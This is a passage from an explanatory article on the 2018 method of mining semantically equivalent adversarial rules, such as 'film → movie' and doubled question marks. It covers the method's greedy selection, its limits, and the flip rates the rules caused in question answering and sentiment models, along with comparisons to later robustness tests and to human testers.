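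The program instead uses a greedy method, adding whichever rule raises the total most at each step. It adds the contraction rule first, bringing the total to 1.7. The "So what" rule would then add nothing, because it ties with the contraction rule on x₁ and does worse on x₂. The spelling rule would add 0.9, so the program picks it and reaches 2.6. The greedy answer is also the best one here, because the only remaining pair, "So what" with the spelling rule, totals 2.5.

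### How good is the greedy list?

With three rules, one can check every pair, but with 1,000 candidates and a budget of 20, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible lists. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that finds the best list efficiently in every case. The greedy method still has a guarantee because of two properties of the total, F(R).

The total is monotone, meaning that an extra rule never lowers it, because a maximum over more rules can't get smaller. It is also submodular, which is the technical name for diminishing returns. If R is contained in a larger set T, and r is a rule outside T, then

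$$F(R \cup \{r\}) - F(R) \geq F(T \cup \{r\}) - F(T)$$

A rule never adds more to a list than it would have added to a shorter part of that list. For any one sentence, a new rule adds only the amount by which it beats the best score so far, and that best score cannot fall as the list grows. In the example, the "So what" rule would add 1.6 to an empty list but 0 to a list that already contains the contraction rule.

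Let OPT be the highest total that any B rules can reach, and let F be the total of the greedy list at some step. If one added all B rules of the best list to the greedy list, the total would be at least OPT. By diminishing returns, the separate gains from those B rules must then add up to at least OPT − F, so at least one of them offers a gain of (OPT − F)/B or more. The greedy method takes the largest gain available, so each step closes at least a fraction 1/B of the remaining gap. After B steps, the gap that remains is at most

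$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{B}\right)^{B} \mathrm{OPT} \leq \frac{1}{e}\,\mathrm{OPT}$$

where e is about 2.718. The greedy total is therefore at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. The guarantee is slightly stronger for short lists: at least 75% for two rules and 64% for 20.

The greedy method can miss the best set of rules. Suppose there are six sentences and every score is 1. One rule covers sentences 1, 2 and 3, a second covers 4, 5 and 6, and a third covers 1, 2, 4 and 5. With a budget of two rules, the best choice is the first and second, which together cover all six sentences. The greedy method picks the third rule first because it covers four sentences, and either of the others then adds only one more, for a total of five. That is 83% of the best possible total, above the guaranteed 75%.

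The guarantee compares the greedy list with other lists drawn from the same candidates and valued by the same scorer. It would hold even if the scorer were wrong about every sentence, so it isn't evidence that the selected rules preserve meaning.

The objective also doesn't measure variety in the ordinary sense. Two rules that look alike can both make the list if they cover different sentences. The rules that Ribeiro and colleagues show for the reading model include one that puts "So" in front of "what" and another that puts "And" there. When two rules cover the same sentence, only the one with the higher score counts for it, even if they expose different faults. This would happen if a spelling change and a change of question word both broke the model on "What color is the tray?"

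The rules may also overfit. Ribeiro and colleagues choose rules based on the adversaries the rules produce on the validation data and report flip rates on the same data, so some rules may look better than they would on fresh sentences. This risk is greater for narrow rules, which depend on a few examples, than for a rule such as What NOUN → Which NOUN.

### The cost in queries

Selection also takes many model queries, because it requires the model's prediction on every sentence that a candidate rule rewrites. Thorne and colleagues put the number on the order of n² for n sentences, since each sentence can yield rules and each rule may apply to every other sentence. In the worst case, ten times as many sentences require roughly a hundred times as many queries. Thorne and colleagues mined rules from 9,999 claims and also from a sample of 1,000, since the full run might be impractical for some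 users.

The model under test should usually need to make fewer predictions, because many sentences propose the same rule and a rule requires new predictions only for the sentences it changes. Filtering before selection also helps, because it uses the translation models instead of the model under test. The translation models still have to score every rewritten sentence, so filtering moves some of the computation to the developer's own machine, which is worthwhile when the model under test is a commercial service that charges for each query.

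### A person accepts or rejects each rule

Finally, a person reads the selected rules and keeps the ones that seem to be real bugs. In the experiment with experts, Ribeiro and colleagues showed each person 20 rules per task, one at a time. The *Supplementary Materials for ACL 2018 Paper* (2018) include the screen for this step, with a note that the experts had thorough instructions to answer "Yes" only if a rule had semantic equivalence. The experts were therefore judging whether a rule preserved meaning, not whether the failure mattered enough to fix.

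When an expert rejected a rule, the program immediately reran the selection on the remaining rules. If a person rejects What is → What's in the worked example, the "So what" rule is no longer redundant. Its gain goes from 0 back to 1.6, so it moves to the top of the list, and the new pair has a value of 2.5. Rerunning the selection can also replace a broad rule with a narrower one. A person who rejects What NOUN → Which NOUN because of "Which time is it?" may next see What color → Which color, which doesn't have that fault.

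The review is quick because one verdict covers every sentence that the rule rewrites, now or later. But the experts could only accept or reject a rule as a whole. They could not repair it, for instance by adding an exception for "time". Ribeiro and colleagues name closer collaboration between people and rules as future work.

### What the rules cannot express

Every rule describes a fixed-length window of neighbouring words. Each position holds a single word or tag, and the rest of the sentence stays unchanged.

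A rule that matches only a short window of words cannot express most reordering. In the 2018 experiments, a crowd worker changed "Also great directing and photography" to "Photography and directing were on point", which no short window can describe in general terms. The hand-written rules of Thorne and colleagues have slots that hold any number of words, so a rule can turn "X is a Y" into "There exists a Y called X". In one of their examples, "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" becomes "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt". This moves a whole phrase in front of the name, whereas a 2018 rule could at most reorder single words inside its window.

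Thorne and colleagues wrote 61 such rules after studying the most common sentence patterns in their training data. Only 19 of the rules preserve the claim's meaning. The other 42 negate it, which reverses the correct label. Their approach needs no queries to the model, but someone must know the dataset well enough to write the patterns. The 2018 program finds its patterns automatically, but they are simpler.

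The rules also handle linked edits in two places poorly. One rule that people rejected was VBP → is, where VBP marks a present-tense verb such as "are". It turned "Where are the water bottles?" into "Where is the water bottles?". To fix the grammar, the rule would also have to change "bottles" to "bottle". The program can propose a rule that covers both changes, because it takes the unbroken run of words from the first change to the last, but that rule matches only sentences with the same number of words between the changes. Tags can't make the noun singular either, because a tag in the replacement copies the matched word unchanged.

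A pattern also includes at most one word of context on either side of the edit, which is too little to distinguish some senses of a word. The rule film → movie works in "the best film of the year" but would turn "a thin film of dust" into "a thin movie of dust". Adding the next word to the pattern doesn't help, because that word is "of" in both phrases.

Some rewordings depend on information outside the sentence. A crowd worker who was shown a photograph with the question "How many suitcases?" wrote "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?". That is a fair paraphrase only if the suitcases in the picture are on a shelf, and the rules can't use the picture. Nie also points out that the method doesn't cover adding or deleting whole sentences, which matters in attacks on reading systems. The sentences Jia and Liang added would fall outside the 2018 definition anyway.

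A richer notation would not remove all of these limits, because the program can only generalise edits that the paraphraser produces, and round-trip translation rarely restructures a whole sentence. According to *Abstract Rule Learning for Paraphrase Generation*, early systems with explicit rules could transform a whole sentence but struggled to write fluent English, while neural paraphrasers write well but tend to make local changes. The paper proposes RULER, which learns general rewriting rules and uses them to guide a neural paraphraser. Paraphrases from a similar system might give the 2018 program larger edits to work from, but its rules would also need slots for whole phrases to describe those edits.

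## What did the rules reveal about question answering models?

Small edits could change the answers of both question answering models that Ribeiro and colleagues tested. The models date from 2015 and 2016, and researchers have since run paraphrase tests on much later systems, so the exact rates matter less today than the kinds of faults the rules revealed.

### The reading model

The reading model is BiDAF, which Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*. To find the stretch of the paragraph that answers a question, the network turns every word of the paragraph and the question into a vector (a list of numbers) that also reflects the words around it. It then compares each paragraph word with each question word to work out which parts of the paragraph are relevant. From this comparison it calculates two probabilities for each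 paragraph word, one that the answer starts there and one that it ends there. The answer is the stretch from word k to word l with the highest product:

$$\max_{k \leq l}\ p^1_k\, p^2_l$$

The model returns only the highest-scoring stretch of text, so a modest shift in the probabilities can change the whole answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct stretch scores 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33 and a wrong one scores 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14. If a rewording changes these scores to 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20 and 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, the model returns the wrong stretch.

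Seo and colleagues trained BiDAF on about 90,000 SQuAD questions. Its answer exactly matched one written by a person on 67.7% of about 10,000 development questions. Ribeiro and colleagues took the version of BiDAF in AllenNLP, an open-source toolkit, and applied their rules to validation questions that it had answered correctly. In the rules below, WP and VBZ again mark wh-pronouns and third-person present-tense verbs. VBD marks a past-tense verb, and VERB marks any verb.

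| Rule | Flip rate | Original question | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ? → ?? | 3% (202 flips) | How long is the Rhine? | 1,230 km | more than 1,050,000 |
| WP is → WP's | 1% (70 flips) | What is the oncorhynchus also called? | chum salmon | keta |
| What VBZ → What's | 2% | What is the NASUWT? | Trade unions | Teachers in Wales |
| What NOUN → Which NOUN | 1% | What resource was mined in the Newcastle area? | coal | wool |
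| What VERB → So what VERB | 2% | What is a new trend in teaching? | Co-teaching | educational institutions |
| What VBD → And what VBD | 2% | What did Tesla develop in 1887? | an induction motor | laboratory |

The counts and percentages are consistent with BiDAF's published accuracy. A 67.7% score on 10,000 questions is about 6,800 correct answers, and 202 and 70 are 3% and 1% of that total.

Doubling the question mark is the clearest case of oversensitivity, because the second mark can't change the question's meaning. The paragraph about the Rhine gives the river's length as about 1,230 km and also mentions that Cologne has more than 1,050,000 inhabitants. With one question mark the model picks the length, and with two it picks the population. The network processes the question both forwards and backwards, so an extra mark at the end can alter the vector of every word before it. This explains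 how the edit can affect the answer, but not why training left the network so sensitive to it, which Ribeiro and colleagues don't explain either.

Some flips are less serious than giving a city's population as the length of a river. In the fish example, the paragraph refers to "chum salmon, Oncorhynchus keta", so "keta" is part of a name for the right fish. In the slides for their talk, Ribeiro and colleagues apply the double question mark to the same question, and the answer becomes "Oncorhynchus keta", which mostly repeats the question.

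Some flips may only shift an answer's boundaries. Seo and colleagues found that half of the 50 ordinary BiDAF errors they sorted were imprecise boundaries, such as "1 to 7" where the expected answer was "articles 1 to 7". If Ribeiro and colleagues accepted only exact matches as correct, a rule that trimmed one word from an answer would count as a full flip. They don't break down the 202 flips, but most of their printed examples show a completely different answer.

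The two contraction rules overlap. Both turn "What is" into "What's", but What VBZ → What's also replaces other verbs, and it flips 2% of correct answers, compared with 1% for the narrower rule. With about 6,800 correct answers, a rate that rounds to 2% means at least 100 flips, so 30 or more must come from questions whose verb wasn't "is". Some of these would be harmless contractions of "What has". Others would start with "What does", a common opening. The rule turns "What does the abbreviation mean?" into "What's the abbreviation mean?", which people say but seldom write. The narrower rule's 1% rate is therefore better evidence that ordinary contractions cause mistakes.

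The "So what" and "And what" rules make a question sound like part of a conversation. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model is not robust to a more conversational style, which seems fair. Crowd workers writing separate questions about a Wikipedia paragraph have little reason to start one with "So", but people talking to a voice assistant might often do so. Adding "So" to "What was Ghandi's work called?" (the misspelling is in the data) changes the model's answer from "Satyagraha" to "Civil Disobedience". Adding "And" to "What was Kenneth Swezey's job?" changes it from "journalist", which is correct, to "sleep".

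### The image model

Zhu and colleagues built the image model and collected the Visual7W questions it answers. The model processes the photograph first and then the question, one word at a time. At each word, an attention mechanism assigns weights to the squares of a 14 × 14 grid over the photograph. The model then calculates how probable each of the four answers is as a continuation and picks the most probable one.

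Random guessing would get 25% of the questions right, and people get about 96%. The copy that Ribeiro and colleagues tested got 55.6% of the validation questions right. They list four rules for it. In the last one, ADV stands for the adverb "where" or "how".

| Rule | Flip rate | Original question | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What NOUN → Which NOUN | 3.9% | What kind of floor is it? | Wood | Marble |
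| WP VBZ → WP's | 3.3% | What has been cut? | Cake | Pizza |
| color → colour | 2.2% | What color is the tray? | Pink | Green |
| ADV is → ADV's | 2.1% | Where is the jet? | Sky | Airport |

The wrong answers look sensible because Zhu and colleagues gave crowd workers the question and the correct answer, but not the photograph, and asked them for three plausible alternatives with different meanings. A jet could well be at an airport, so the model has to use the photograph to rule out that answer. Different edits to the same question can also lead to different mistakes. The model correctly answers "Gray" to "What color is the jet?", but it answers "White" to "Which color is the jet?" and "Blue" to "What colour is the jet?"

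Ribeiro and colleagues write that the four rules together flip more than 10% of the predictions in the validation data, and call this a critical concern for anyone evaluating the model for production. The 10% must refer to correct predictions only. Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016), in *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, count 28,020 questions in the validation set, so the model got about 15,600 right. The four rules' flip rates add up to 11.5% of those, or about 1,800 flips, while 10% of all predictions would be about 2,800.

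They also find it interesting that two such different models have similar bugs, in that both make mistakes with contractions and with "Which". Part of the similarity comes from the method, though, because the same translation models proposed the edits for both tasks, and the same few rewordings of English questions were bound to turn up in both searches. The shared rules still expose real faults in both models, but the overlap is weak evidence that these are the most important faults they share.

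### Why "Which" and "colour" cause mistakes

Ribeiro and colleagues explain two of the image rules. They write that the model is fragile to "Which" questions because the training set has no questions of this form, and that the spelling rule "probably stems from an American bias in data collection". They state the first explanation as a fact and the second as a guess, but they test neither.

The missing form comes from the design of the dataset. Zhu and colleagues built it around seven question words but used "which" only for a separate task, where the model answers by choosing one of several boxes drawn on the photograph. All the questions with written answers begin with one of the other six words, so a model trained only on those had no examples of how to answer a question that starts with "Which". A validation set with the same design could not reveal this gap.

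The gap may not have caused the flips, because a model can fail on "Which" even when the form is in its training data. *TyDi QA* (2020), which introduced a later question answering dataset, compared the two collections and found that 5% of *SQuAD*'s development questions use "which" and 51% use "what". If the training questions have a similar mix, the reading model, BiDAF, saw several thousand examples with "which". Yet the same rule, What NOUN → Which NOUN, flips 1% of its correct answers.

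The image model also answers "Which" questions correctly more often than the explanation suggests. Jabri and colleagues count about 5,000 colour questions among the 42,031 test questions, or 12%. Many of those start with "What color", and the rule also matches "What kind" and "What type" questions. If the rule applies to at least 12% of the correctly answered questions and flips 3.9%, then at least two-thirds of the answers it could flip stay correct, even though no training question starts with "Which". The lack of such questions in training is probably part of the cause, but it isn't enough on its own to produce a mistake.

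One reason so many answers survive may be that the model can do fairly well without the question. Zhu and colleagues tested a simpler version of the network with the question blanked out, and it got 42.2% of the "what" questions right, compared with 48.9% with the question. Jabri and colleagues trained a small network on the answer choices alone. It scored 52.9%, close to the full model's score, apparently because the correct answers differ systematically from the wrong ones that crowd workers made up. When the choices already favour the correct answer, an unfamiliar first word in the question will often make no difference.

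The explanation for "colour" is plausible and has some outside support. Zhu and colleagues drew their questions from a larger project, *Visual Genome* (2016), in which about 93% of the crowd workers were in the United States. American workers would nearly always type "color". This matters more because the image model represents each word by its position in a vocabulary list, so "color" and "colour" are unrelated entries despite their similar spelling. If "colour" is missing from the training questions, training never adjusts its vector.

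BiDAF has more information about rare spellings. It builds part of each word's vector from the word's letters and takes the rest from a table that earlier researchers computed from a much larger body of text. Seo and colleagues conjecture that the letters help with rare words. Ribeiro and colleagues show no spelling rule for BiDAF, but SQuAD probably has too few colour questions for such a rule to rank highly anyway.

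Counting how often each spelling occurs in the training data could test the guess about "colour". Adding a few hundred real "Which" or "colour" questions to that data, then checking whether the flips went away, could test the causal claim for either rule. Ribeiro and colleagues did something similar when they used the four image rules to generate extra training data, but they added all four kinds of example at once. They don't explain why contractions, conversational openings or double question marks cause flips. A lack of training examples is the obvious possible explanation for these too, but it is also untested.

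### How to read a flip rate

A flip rate is the number of flips divided by all the correct predictions, including those for questions that the rule leaves unchanged. It therefore combines two quantities:

$$\frac{\text{flips}}{\text{correct}} = \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{correct}} \times \frac{\text{flips}}{\text{matches}}$$

"Matches" are the correctly answered questions that contain the rule's pattern. The first fraction on the right is how common the pattern is, and the second is how often the edit causes a mistake when it applies. A rare edit that nearly always causes a mistake can have the same flip rate as a common edit that seldom does.

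The reading group whose discussion Nie reports raised this objection using the spelling rule as an example. They suggested that only 2.2% of the questions might contain the word "color", in which case a 2.2% flip rate would mean that the rule succeeded every time. The figures from Jabri and colleagues make this unlikely. If about 12% of the correctly answered questions are about colours, the rule succeeds on roughly 2.2 / 12, or 18%, of them. This estimate is rough because the 12% comes from the test set and a few colour questions may not contain the word.

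By the same calculation, the "So what" rule has a higher success rate than the double question mark rule, despite its lower flip rate. Almost every SQuAD question ends in a question mark, so the double question mark rule has a success rate of about 3%, the same as its flip rate. The "So what" rule can match at most the 51% of questions that use "what", so its 2% flip rate implies a success rate of at least about 4%.

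| Rule | Model | Flip rate | Share of questions it can change | Success rate where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ? → ?? | reading | 3% | nearly all | about 3% |
| What VERB → So what VERB | reading | 2% | at most about 51% | about 4% or more |
| color → colour | image | 2.2% | about 12% | about 18% |

The double question mark has the highest flip rate of the three rules, but the spelling rule is about six times as likely to cause a mistake in a question it changes. A developer deciding what to fix first may care about the total number of mistakes, while someone looking for the cause of a fault learns more from how often a rule succeeds when it applies. Ribeiro and colleagues report only flip rates, though they could easily have added the number of matches for each rule.

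A flip rate counts only answers that go from right to wrong, so it doesn't measure the loss of accuracy. An edit may also correct some wrong answers. Suppose a program guesses at random among four choices on 1,600 questions and gets about 400 right. If a rewording makes it guess again, about 300 of those 400 answers become wrong, a flip rate of 75%. But about 300 of the 1,200 wrong answers become right, so accuracy stays at about 25%.

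The image model does much better than guessing, but some of its correct answers must be lucky, and almost any disturbance will lose a few of them. A 3.9% flip rate on 55.6% of the questions lowers accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points. If the rule also changes 3.9% of the wrong answers, and a third of those changes land on the correct choice, accuracy would regain about 0.6 points, for a net loss of 1.6. The real net loss could be higher or lower, because Ribeiro and colleagues left out questions that the model had originally got wrong. Their flip rate therefore also leaves out every switch from one wrong answer to another. It thus overstates the damage to accuracy and understates how often the model's answer depends on the wording.

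Counting only flips from right to wrong is reasonable for finding bugs, because a user who gets a wrong answer after using a contraction isn't helped when another user's contraction produces a right one. The 10% figure is harder to apply to a product, because it is the rate if every question that could take one of the four edits had it. If a fifth of users write "What's" where the dataset has "What is", the contraction rule would flip about a fifth of 3.3%, or 0.7%, of the correct answers. But nearly every colour question from British users would contain "colour", so the rate for the spelling rule would apply to them almost in full.

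## What did the rules reveal about sentiment models?

The rules that Ribeiro and colleagues mined from their sentiment model mostly swap one neutral everyday word for another. Replacing "film" with "movie" can change a correct positive prediction to an incorrect negative one. The reason is easier to see here than in the question answering models, because the sentiment classifier does little more than add up the contributions of individual words.

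### How fastText classifies a sentence

The classifier is fastText, a simple and very fast baseline proposed in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016). In training it learns a vector for every word and, optionally, for every pair of neighbouring words. To classify a sentence, it averages the sentence's vectors and multiplies the average by a table of weights to get a score for each label.

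Single words carry no information about order. Word pairs restore a little of it, since "not good" and "not bad" become separate entries. With pairs, fastText correctly labelled 95.7% of Yelp reviews as positive or negative, the same share as a deep network. Each pass over the training data took fastText about three seconds and the deep network at least 28 minutes.

For a task with two labels, each word's whole vector comes down to a single number. Zolotov and Kung (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, proved this by moving the table of weights inside the average:

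$$B\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} B x_i$$

Here xᵢ is the vector of the i-th word, N is the number of words, and B is the table. Each Bxᵢ is a short list with one score per label. With two labels only the difference between the scores matters, so we can write it as one number wᵢ:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i, \qquad P(\text{positive}) = \frac{e^{s}}{1+e^{s}}$$

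The prediction is positive when s is above zero. Zolotov and Kung don't analyze word pairs, but pairs are averaged in the same way as words, so the same algebra applies to them.

The word "film" therefore has one fixed number, which pushes every sentence containing it the same way. The word would be neutral only if that number were exactly zero, and nothing in training requires that. When fastText trains on a positive sentence, it pushes every word in it equally towards positive, whether the word is "excellent" or "film". "Excellent" ends up with a high number because it appears mostly in positive sentences. The pushes on "film" mostly cancel, but any imbalance in the training reviews leaves its number above or below zero.

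### The rules and their flip rates

Ribeiro and colleagues trained fastText on Rotten Tomatoes movie reviews, using single words, word pairs and vectors of 50 numbers. They applied it to sentence-length IMDB reviews to imitate a developer who trains a model on a public dataset and uses it on new text of a similar kind. The model mislabelled 22.1% of the unedited validation sentences. In the last rule below, DET stands for a determiner such as "the".

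| Rule | Flip rate | Original sentence | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| movie → film | 2% | Yeah, the movie pretty much sucked. | negative | positive |
| film → movie | 1% | Excellent film. | positive | negative |
| is → was | 4% | Ray Charles is legendary. | positive | negative |
| this → that | 1% | Now this is a movie I really dislike. | negative | positive |
| DET NOUN is → it is | 1% | The movie is terrible. | negative | positive |

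The change of tense has the highest flip rate, but it is also the edit that least clearly preserves meaning. "Is" probably occurs in many more sentences than "film", which may be enough to explain why the rule ranks first. Ribeiro and colleagues again do not report how many sentences each rule rewrites.

The move from Rotten Tomatoes to IMDB means these rates aren't a clean measure of oversensitivity. A model can be oversensitive to "film" on any text, or it can have learned a pattern that holds on Rotten Tomatoes and fails on IMDB. If Rotten Tomatoes reviewers reserve "film" for movies they admire, the word is real evidence there, and it is sensible for a classifier to use it. Running the same rules on held-out Rotten Tomatoes sentences would have separated the two effects, but Ribeiro and colleagues report flip rates only for IMDB. Their set-up is realistic, though, and the cause may not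 matter much to a developer who will deploy on IMDB.

### What the model seems to have learned about "film" and "movie"

The paper gives two examples for each of the two noun rules. In both examples of the first rule, replacing "movie" with "film" turns a negative prediction positive, as in "This is not movie making". In both examples of the reverse rule, the prediction changes from positive to negative, even for "I'll give this film 10 out of 10!". These changes are consistent with the model having learned "film" as mildly positive and "movie" as mildly negative.

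That is an inference from four published examples. Ribeiro and colleagues treated the model as a black box, so they didn't look up the two numbers. They also didn't count how often each word occurs in positive and negative training reviews. Either check would settle whether the inference is right.

A toy calculation shows how the swap would work. It uses invented weights of +0.5 for "excellent", +0.2 for "film", −0.6 for "movie", +0.7 for "superb" and +0.4 for "moving". It gives all other words a weight of 0 and leaves out word pairs.

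| Sentence | Sum | Average s | P(positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent film | 0.7 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Excellent movie | −0.1 | −0.05 | 49% |
| Excellent film with superb acting and a moving story | 1.8 | 0.20 | 55% |
| Excellent movie with superb acting and a moving story | 1.0 | 0.11 | 53% |

The swap lowers the sum by 0.8 in both sentences, but only the short one changes its label.

The invented weight for "movie" has to be larger than the weight for "excellent", or the short sentence would stay positive. So "movie" may be more than mildly negative in the real model, unless "excellent" is weaker than a reader would expect. "Excellent" could be weak if it was rare in training. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) counted words in a sample of SST-2, a standard set of labelled movie review sentences and phrases that also comes from Rotten Tomatoes. Only about 3% of the positive items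 contained any of "great", "excellent", "fine", "admirable" or "promisingly". The pair "excellent movie" could also have helped make the prediction negative, since fastText gives it its own weight.

If the inference about "movie" is right, changing "movie" to "film" would also raise the scores of favourable reviews, including some that the model had wrongly classified as negative. The 2% flip rate would not show these improvements.

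### Why short sentences are the most exposed

Dividing by N shrinks every word's contribution by the same factor and can't turn a positive sum into a negative one, so the averaging isn't to blame, even though a swap moves the average more in a short sentence. In the toy example, the swap moves the average by 0.4 in the two-word sentence and by only 0.09 in the nine-word one.

"Superb" and "moving" protect the longer sentence by adding 1.1 to the sum, which is more than the swap subtracts. "Excellent movie" has only "excellent" to offset the swap.

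Word pairs make short sentences even more sensitive to a swap. "Excellent film" has three entries, two words and a pair, and swapping "film" changes two-thirds of them. A 20-word sentence has 39 entries, and swapping a word in the middle changes three, or a thirteenth. The prediction for a long sentence can still flip if its praise and criticism nearly cancel, but a short sentence can flip without that balance.

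The ten sentences that Ribeiro and colleagues print to illustrate the sentiment rules each have at most eight words. That fits the explanation, though short examples are also easier to print. Longer sentences can be vulnerable too. In another of their examples, a 13-word sentence about characters who are easy to love, contracting "They are" to "They're" changes the prediction.

### Some of the flips need word pairs

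Fixed scores for individual words can't explain all the rules. Replacing "this" with "that" flips the prediction for "Now this is a movie I really dislike" from negative to positive, but for "The camera really likes her in this movie" from positive to negative. If the models only added up word scores, the replacement would shift every total in the same direction.

The word pairs must be responsible. The edit changes "now this" and "this is" to "now that" and "that is" in the first sentence, and "in this" and "this movie" to "in that" and "that movie" in the second. Many of these pairs are much rarer than the words in them, so a handful of training reviews can determine whether the model treats a pair as positive or negative.

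The phrase "it is" may be another case. Changing "The dialog is atrocious" to "It is atrocious" makes the prediction positive, and the original sentence has no "movie" whose removal could explain the flip. Changing "It is a really good show to watch" to "It was a really good show to watch" makes the prediction negative. Both flips would follow if "it is" pushed predictions toward positive, but two examples are weak evidence.

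### Do classifiers that read context have the same fault?

Ribeiro and colleagues found it surprising that predictions changed even in sentences with strongly worded opinions. This is less surprising for a model that adds up fixed weights for words and word pairs. BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used transformer models, compute each word's vector from the whole sentence, so "film" can affect the prediction in one sentence and have almost no effect in another. The 2018 result is direct evidence only about a linear classifier with word pairs, but transformers could pick up the same associations because they train on the same lopsided reviews.

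The closest later test is in CheckList, where Ribeiro and colleagues replaced neutral words in airline tweets with other neutral words, such as changing "the nightmare continues" to "our nightmare continues". They counted a failure when the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on the movie reviews in SST-2, each failed 10.2% of the time. The commercial services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed 9.4%, 16.2% and 12.4% of the time.

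These figures are higher than the 1% to 4% for fastText, but they don't show that transformers are worse. The CheckList figure covers only the edited tweets, so it is closer to a rule's success rate than to its flip rate. The replacements also preserve meaning less closely. One of them turns "should I be concerned that I'm about to fly" into "should I be concerned when I'm about to fly", which is a different question. The transformers were also trained on movie reviews and tested on tweets, a bigger change than from Rotten Tomatoes to IMDB.

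Another CheckList test is more directly relevant to "Excellent movie". It used short sentences with a clear opinion, such as "That cabin crew is extraordinary". BERT got all of them right, and RoBERTa got 0.2% wrong. In these models, a neutral noun seems to rarely outweigh a strong adjective, even in very short sentences.

When a sentence contains no opinion, its neutral words decide the prediction. On sentences such as "The company is Australian", BERT failed to predict neutral 94.6% of the time and RoBERTa 81.8%. Both had trained only on positive and negative examples. Some of the resulting biases are ugly. In sentences of the form "I am a black woman", BERT always predicted negative when the adjective was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when it was "Asian" or "straight".

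In *Identifying and Measuring Token-Level Sentiment Bias in Pre-trained Language Models with Prompts*, Garg, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) tested 400 words that a sentiment dictionary lists as neutral for such leanings. They mainly used RoBERTa models, with 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative reviews. One test put "It was" and a blank after each review and compared the probability the model gave each word as the filler after positive and after negative reviews. The other added a word to the end of a review five, ten or fifteen times and measured how the accuracy of the sentiment labels changed.

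They report that 39.25% of the neutral words leaned toward one sentiment. Further training on sentiment examples more than doubled the number of leaning words in the first test, for both sizes of RoBERTa. This supports the idea that sentiment training gives neutral words a polarity in transformers too. But real reviews don't end with the same word repeated five times, so the result is weak evidence of how often a single natural swap would flip a label.

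Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments suggest that such flips are uncommon when a review contains plenty of opinion. They trained BERT on SST-2 and on IMDB reviews, had a language model rewrite texts to remove particular sentiment words while keeping the sentiment, and measured the change in the predicted probability. The average change was 0.26 percentage points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB, and none of the 13 word patterns they tested had a significant effect. These were opinion words like "superb" and "worst", so the test doesn't cover "film" and "movie", but it does show that BERT's predictions seldom depend on one particular word. The result comes from a single training run, and a few predictions could still have flipped even though the average change was small.

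The same method gave a very different result for classifiers of toxic online comments. Removing religious words such as "Christian" and "Muslim" lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 percentage points. That is an upper limit on the effect of the religious words alone, because the rewrites could also remove insults and other flagged patterns. Still, a transformer can evidently attach a strong polarity to neutral words when its training data links them to a label.

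An attacker who can choose a different word for every sentence does much better than any fixed rule. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) tested five transformers that classify Bangla text by sentiment. The most effective attack masked words and had a language model fill the gaps, succeeding up to 54.2% of the time. However, the replacement words may change the meaning, and this kind of attack targets the words that most influence the prediction. The result therefore measures how well a deliberate search can do, whereas film → movie is an edit that a reviewer could make without noticing.

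## Could people have found the same failures without the rules?

Edits like film → movie look obvious in hindsight. Ribeiro and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether testers find such edits unaided. People reworded single sentences in the first and wrote search-and-replace rules in the second. Both used the image question model and the fastText sentiment classifier, because in those tasks people can quickly judge whether an answer is right and whether two wordings mean the same thing.

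### Ten attempts at one sentence

For each task, the researchers picked 100 random examples that the model had got right and showed each one to three crowd workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker had ten attempts to change the model's prediction by rewording the sentence without changing its meaning, and learned after each attempt whether the prediction had changed. The worker then chose the successful rewording closest in meaning to the original.

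The program's entry for the same sentence was the adversary with the highest semantic score (SEA). For a third entry, HSEA, the program supplied its five highest-scoring adversaries, and workers only had to pick the closest one.

Other workers rated each rewording against the original, from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (exactly the same meaning). For image questions, they could also see the photograph. At least ten people rated each rewording, and it counted as equivalent if the median rating was 4 or more, so it could pass even if several raters thought the meaning had shifted.

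Three workers on 100 sentences make 300 comparisons:

| Who produced an equivalent adversary | Image: person vs SEA | Image: person vs HSEA | Sentiment: person vs SEA | Sentiment: person vs HSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 54 | 63 | 31 | 36 |
| Only the person | 47 | 38 | 45 | 40 |
| Only the SEA or HSEA | 54 | 72 | 47 | 63 |
| Neither | 145 | 127 | 177 | 161 |

People succeeded on 101 of 300 image questions (34%) and on 25% of the sentiment examples. The program alone reached 36% and 26%, and the assisted choice reached 45% and 33%. The people's rates are the sum of the first two rows, and the other rates are the sum of the first and third.

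The automatic method therefore only tied with people. The abstract of the 2018 paper says that it generates good adversaries "for more instances than humans", which fairly describes only the version where a person makes the final choice. The paper also doesn't clearly separate the two versions when it compares its sentiment results with HotFlip's word swaps. It gives the success rate of SEAs as about 33%, but that is the rate with human help, and the rate for the program alone was 26%.

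The sample is also smaller than 300, because the comparisons cover only 100 sentences. The program made one entry per sentence, so its 108 successes on image questions are almost certainly 36 sentences counted three times. With 100 sentences, luck can easily move a rate of 36% by five points, more than the two-point gap. The assisted choice's leads of 11 and 8 points are more believable, since they appear on both tasks and have an obvious cause. The top-scoring adversary sometimes changes the meaning, but a good one is often among the next four, and people spot it easily.

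The design favours the program in two ways. The program could query the model on every candidate above the threshold, while each person had ten attempts. The published table also scores the three workers separately, although a developer who hired three testers would care about their combined findings. The workers' 101 successes on image questions must cover at least 34 different sentences and could cover many more, but the table doesn't show how many.

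### What each side missed

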